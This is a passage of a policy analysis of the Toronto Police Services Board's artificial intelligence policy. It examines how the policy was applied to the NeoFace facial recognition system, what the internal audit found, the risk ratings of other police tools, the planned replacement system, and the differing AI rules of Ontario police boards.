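Kate Robertson, a criminal and human rights lawyer who had co-written the submission with Thomasen, welcomed the broader definition of mass surveillance. She thought the policy also seemed to ban the kind of commercial predictive policing software that had been popular in cities like Los Angeles. She is right about software that rates people, but software that only forecasts places seems closer to the High Risk category.

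Her main criticism was that police don't have to seek independent verification that a tool is reliable, necessary and proportionate. The policy addresses this slightly by raising a Moderate Risk tool to High if it lacks independent validation. But facial recognition systems are already High Risk, so the rule gives police no extra reason to have them independently tested. The chief must supply evidence of accuracy "based on industry standards", but that evidence could come from the vendor.

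Robertson also warned that the Service could train new software on its own records, and gave carding as an example of the contentious ways police had collected them. The example is puzzling because the current text bans AI tools from using street-check data. She may have meant police records more generally, and her objection still applies to those, because the policy rates training on existing Service data as only a Moderate Risk by itself.

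Anna Artyushina, a data governance researcher at York University, liked the risk-based approach but thought the Board should have first asked why police need these tools. The policy partly addresses her concern by requiring the chief to explain the operational need for each High or Moderate Risk tool and show how it would improve on current practice. However, the Board considers that need one purchase at a time, and it hears the case from the chief, who wants to buy the tool.

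The policy requires the chief to report the source of the training data and evaluate the vendor's human rights record. It does not compel vendors to identify their training data or disclose past human rights violations, although Lorinc described it as doing so. But the policy classes data from an unknown source as Extreme Risk, so a vendor that won't say where its data came from should lose the sale.

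The Board also left out the anonymous reporting channel for officers that the IPC had proposed. Scassa doubted that this was a great loss, because whistle-blower laws elsewhere in Canada haven't been especially effective. The channel might have mattered more than usual in Toronto, because many officers knew about Clearview before the chief did.

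## How the policy was applied to facial recognition already in use

When the Board approved its policy in February 2022, Toronto police had been using facial recognition for almost four years. Their system, NeoFace Reveal, comes from the technology company NEC and searches the Service's own arrest photographs. The policy already classed facial recognition as High Risk, so the rules for existing tools should have been easier to apply to it than to other tools.

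### From image to suspect

The most detailed account of a search comes from the Service's internal auditors, whose report appears in the Toronto Police Service Board's *Public Meeting Agenda* (2025) for 4 March. An investigator with a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a still from a shop's security camera, emails a request form to Forensic Identification Services. An analyst there runs the picture through NeoFace, which maps the face and compares it with the arrest photographs. The software gives each photograph a similarity score between 0 and 10,000, labels anything above 5,000 a "hit", and returns up to 200 faces.

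The analyst then compares the faces by eye. The scores don't determine which faces go to the investigator. The inspector in charge told the auditors that staff give the scores "zero weight" because the software is old. If the analyst finds a likely match, the investigator receives the name of a "potential candidate" and must find other evidence before arresting or charging that person.

The Toronto Police Service lists several safeguards in its public AI inventory. Only two trained analysts may run searches, the database contains only lawfully obtained photographs, and police disclose their use of the system when a case is prosecuted. These are big improvements on Clearview, which more than 100 officers searched for themselves. The most important safeguard is the human check of the results, but it is difficult. The software picks out the faces that most resemble the suspect from about 1.5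 million photographs, so an innocent person on the list may look very much like the suspect.

The Service also says that NeoFace reduces bias by matching on the image alone. That keeps a person's name or address out of the comparison, but a face still shows skin colour, sex and age. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition tender for Toronto police draws interest from major vendors*, US government tests found that most algorithms were more likely to misidentify people with darker skin, women and the elderly, although the most accurate ones showed very small differences. NeoFace could fall anywhere in that range, because neither the audit nor the inventory contains an error rate for any racial group.

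### What the early figures leave out

Police ran 2,591 searches between March 2018 and the chief's report to the Board in May 2019, according to Biometric Update's *Toronto police using facial recognition as Canadian government ponders rules*. The system had cost $451,718 by then, and a provincial grant for modernizing the police paid for it. Press reports of the chief's figures said that about 60% of searches produced possible matches and about 80% of those led to an identification, which would mean that nearly half of all searches identified someone.

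The two percentages don't show how often facial recognition produced the wrong name. If an investigator pursued an innocent man for a week before ruling him out, he wouldn't appear in either figure. The figures also aren't broken down by race, so they would be the same even if most of the false leads involved Black men.

Another reason for caution is that the auditors could not vouch for the Service's counts of searches, possible matches or arrests, partly because staff kept them by hand in a spreadsheet. In 30 of the 151 case files the auditors reviewed, the spreadsheet showed an arrest although police had made none and had none pending. The inspector explained that the "arrest" column was meant to show whether the analyst had identified the right person. Even if that is so, anyone who used the column to count arrests resulting from the system would have got the wrong number.

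### Section 19 and the January 2024 inventory

Under section 19 of the policy, the chief must report any existing tool rated High or Moderate Risk "as soon as it is identified" and explain the rating. The chief must also provide a plan to pause the tool's use within three months, evaluate its risks and any harm it may cause, mitigate them, and seek the Board's approval to continue using it.

The pause gives Section 19 its force, because police must stop using the tool while they study it. However, the section sets no minimum length for the pause and doesn't explicitly require the tool to stay off until the Board votes. The Board probably didn't intend a pause of only a few hours, but the text allows one.

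The Service finished assessing its existing tools almost a year before the deadline. But because the Board already knew about NeoFace, the chief could have reported it under section 19 in the spring of 2022, without waiting for that assessment. The inventory that rated NeoFace High Risk went to the Board on 11 January 2024, nearly two years after the policy took effect.

The day before that meeting, Patricia DeGuire wrote to the Board again. In the Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Approval of high-risk technologies under the Toronto Police Services Board's Policy* (2024), she quoted section 19 and said the Commission knew of no public assessment of the system and no planned pause. She couldn't tell whether the meeting materials were meant to be the report that section 19 requires. If they were, she wrote, they didn't contain enough information about the pause, the possible harms or the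 plan to mitigate them. She warned that failing to address these elements significantly raised the risk of violating the Code.

Patricia Kosseim, by then the province's privacy commissioner, wrote on the same day. In her letter, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Update on the Implementation of the Board's Policy* (2024), she expressed concern that the Board might finish reviewing the system at the meeting, before her office had published its guidance on facial recognition and arrest photographs. She attached an advance copy of the guidance, which advises police to publish a privacy impact assessment or a summary of it, test the whole system for bias and inaccuracy, and use it only to identify people reasonably suspected of serious offences.

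The Toronto Police Services Board amended the policy's definition of AI on 11 January, but it is less clear what happened to NeoFace. The Board's notice of the meeting mentioned neither a request to approve the system nor a plan to pause it. In June 2026, the Service's inventory still listed NeoFace as its only High Risk tool, with no mention of a pause or an approval. Colin Stairs, the Service's chief information officer, told Ricochet Media in 2025 that the system handled about 4,000 searches a year and that its scope had not changed since police introduced it.

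This evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that police kept using NeoFace without a pause. There is a reasonable case for continuing, since investigators would have lost some leads during a pause, possibly in serious cases, and the system already had more safeguards than most. But section 19 still requires a pause in the version of the policy on the Board's website. If the Board thought a pause was unnecessary, it could have changed that section at the meeting where it changed the definition of AI.

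### Whose photographs are in the database

Four weeks before the meeting, the Commission had published *From Impact to Action*, the final report of its inquiry into anti-Black racism by the Toronto police. Kosseim's letter endorsed two of the report's recommendations. The first was that the Service limit its use of AI until it had carried out privacy and human rights assessments and consulted the Commission, the IPC and experts on racial bias in algorithms. The second was that it delete photographs, fingerprints and other biometric information from charges that did not lead to a conviction. The IPC suggested deleting this information after a short fixed period, such as a year after the case ended.

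The second recommendation matters because NeoFace can only match people whose photographs are in the database. If police charged a man with theft and kept his photograph after the prosecutor dropped the case, NeoFace would compare his face with thousands of pictures of suspects every year. If a neighbour who looked like him but had never been arrested then robbed a shop, the software might well suggest the first man. It could not suggest the neighbour, because his photograph would not be in the database.

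The Commission found that police charged Black people at a disproportionately high rate, and that Black people were overrepresented in cases where the charges were withdrawn. Black people are therefore more likely to be in the first man's position. Even with an algorithm that was equally accurate for everyone, they would bear more of the risk of a false match. The Commission made this argument about records of police stops in 2021, and it also applies to photographs.

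The number of people this affects is hard to estimate. Kosseim thought it conceivable that tens or even hundreds of thousands of the photographs showed people with no convictions and no outstanding charges. She cited the Commission's finding that 68% of charges in Ontario in 2018–19 were stayed or withdrawn. But that percentage can't be applied directly to Toronto's 1.5 million photographs, because it covers all of Ontario and counts charges rather than people, and someone who faces five charges may be convicted of one.

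Deletion would also make the police miss some correct matches, since prosecutors sometimes drop charges against guilty people. But a database of everyone in the city would also produce more correct matches, and few people would accept that as a reason to build one.

### The tools that the Service rated Low Risk

Kosseim also objected to the Low Risk ratings the Service had given the other four tools in the inventory: an automated fingerprint identification system, a licence plate reader for police cars, another for parking enforcement, and BriefCam, which scans long video recordings for particular objects or licence plates. She thought none of these ratings was reasonable because all four tools could help identify people for arrest, detention or questioning, which is one of the policy's High Risk criteria. Fingerprint matching also links biometrics to personal information, which is a separate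 ground for a High rating.

She is clearly right about fingerprints under the policy's wording. The parking reader is her weakest example because it looks for plates, not people, but an alert about a stolen car could easily lead police to question the driver. The Service can fairly point out that a trained examiner checks every fingerprint result, but a trained analyst also checks every NeoFace result, and the Service rated that system High.

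In June 2026 the inventory still rated all four Low Risk. The Service had a practical reason to prefer that rating. Under section 19, a High or Moderate rating would have required a plan to pause fingerprint matching, and a pause would have disrupted investigations across the city. A rule this strict gives police a reason to underrate the tools they depend on most. The Board could have avoided this problem by letting essential tools keep running under temporary conditions while it reviewed them.

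The change to the definition of AI drew a milder response. The original definition was deliberately broad, but Dubi Kanengisser, by then the Board's executive director, reported that it had caught no relevant tool that the core definition would have missed. To save work, Kanengisser recommended using only the core definition. The current text still covers neural networks, computer vision and predictive technologies, so the change probably made little difference to the tools on the list.

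Kosseim warned that existing software can acquire AI functions without its users fully realizing it. For example, a vendor might add face matching to a video player in a routine update. She recommended that the Service regularly recheck any technology that affects privacy, including technology it had earlier decided was not AI.

### What the auditors found

The Service's audit committee approved the facial recognition audit on 27 September 2023, but the report did not reach the Board's public agenda until March 2025. In January 2024, Kosseim was still asking the Board to allow time for the police to complete the audit, evidently unaware that they already had.

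The auditors sampled searches from 2021 and 2022. They identified 10 compliance issues, made 13 recommendations, and rated the overall risk to the Service as moderate. However, all 151 case files contained the proper request form, and everyone who had run a search had first completed the required FBI training.

The most worrying result is that the auditors found no sign of corroborating evidence in 17 of the 62 files that involved an arrest, even though the rules say a match is not enough for an arrest. The auditors' summary describes this as a failure to record evidence that officers may have had. But the managers' response refers to cases that "did not possess the necessary corroborating evidence", which is a more serious problem. Managers reminded detectives of the procedure.

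Some officers had also entered potential candidates as suspects in police records based only on the facial recognition search. That label could affect how officers later treat a person, even if the investigation produces no results. The auditors recommended forbidding the practice.

Officers also routinely requested searches for minor offences such as theft from liquor stores, sometimes before the case had a lead investigator. The auditors recommended requiring the lead investigator's approval. The IPC's guidance focuses on serious offences and would probably exclude many of these searches.

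Analysts must write bench notes explaining why they think two faces match, but 63 of the 106 files with a potential candidate had no notes attached. The inspector blamed the workload of the two analysts and said he had asked for two more and a clerk, but the inventory still listed only two analysts in June 2026. At 4,000 searches a year, each would handle about eight searches a working day, with up to 200 faces to consider in each search. Without the notes, a supervisor or defence lawyer would find it hard to check the analyst's reasoning, which is the main protection against a bad match.

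Several of the remaining problems were about security. Three support staff shared an administrator account, so nobody could tell which of them had made a change. Eight of the 16 people with access to the system had retired or no longer used it, and the Service fixed this within two days.

The auditors did not set out to assess whether the system works equally well for different groups, or whether the Service had followed section 19. A 2017 privacy impact assessment had recommended that the Service consider a policy on acceptable rates of false matches and missed matches. The auditors decided that the recommendation did not apply, because a person makes the final comparison. That is a weak reason, because the Service could give analysts pictures of people whose identities it already knew, count how often the analysts and the software were wrong, and compare the results by race.

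### The planned replacement

The Service invited bids for a new system in December 2024 and closed the competition on 14 February 2025. Ricochet Media obtained documents showing that 11 companies were interested, including NEC and Idemia, the French company that supplies Toronto's fingerprint system. The police told Ricochet that they would use the new software "with no changes to processes or scope".

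An earlier request to vendors makes that hard to accept entirely. The request included an "unsolved database" that would keep comparing unidentified suspects with each new arrest photograph. At present, an analyst runs a search when an investigator asks for one. The new feature would compare the photograph of a woman arrested for shoplifting with stored pictures of unidentified suspects in other cases, even though no investigator had reason to connect her with them. Stairs replied that the fingerprint system already works this way, and that an analyst would still have to approve every lead. Both points are reasonable, but the process would still differ from the current one because searches would run without an investigator's request.

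Kristen Thomasen, whose 2021 submission had called for a moratorium on such tools, told Ricochet that constant searching could lead police to scrutinize people who had done nothing wrong. The Service's scoring key for bids gave high weight to matching people in masks, hats and hoods. Both robbers and protesters wear these, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association feared that people would be discouraged from demonstrating. Stairs said that police do not use facial recognition for live surveillance.

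The policy gives the Board a second chance here, because the chief would need its approval before buying a product that the Service has never used, and there would be no dispute about how section 19 applies. The Service wanted the winning bidder to have its system running within a year of the contract. The inventory still named NeoFace 16 months after bidding closed, so the Service had probably awarded the contract late or not at all.

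The Toronto Police Services Board was due to review the whole policy by the end of February 2025, three years after adopting it. In August 2026, the review date was still blank on the Board's copy of the policy.

### Different rules across Ontario

The province has left police boards to write their own rules on AI, and several have done so since Toronto. The Durham Regional Police Service Board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) took effect in October 2024, and the York Regional Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Technology Policy* (2026) followed in February 2026. London's board has also approved a policy, according to Global News' *London police latest Ontario force to introduce artificial intelligence framework*. The Peel Police Service Board was still reporting on its public consultations in April 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026).

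The boards don't all use the same risk categories. The Hamilton Police Service Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* refers to "moderate, high or critical" risk, while Toronto's policy has five levels and a list of banned uses. Local rules let a board respond to its own community, and Toronto might never have had a policy if its board had waited for the province. But police in York and Peel were already using Idemia's facial recognition by early 2025, so York's board, like Toronto's, adopted its policy after its officers had the technology.

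The Law Commission of Ontario has called for provincial rules, as the Human Rights Commission did in 2021. Until the province acts, the rules for running a suspect's face through facial recognition will depend on which police service is handling the case. A suspect filmed stealing on the south side of Steeles Avenue, Toronto's northern boundary, comes under a different police board's policy than one filmed on the north side.
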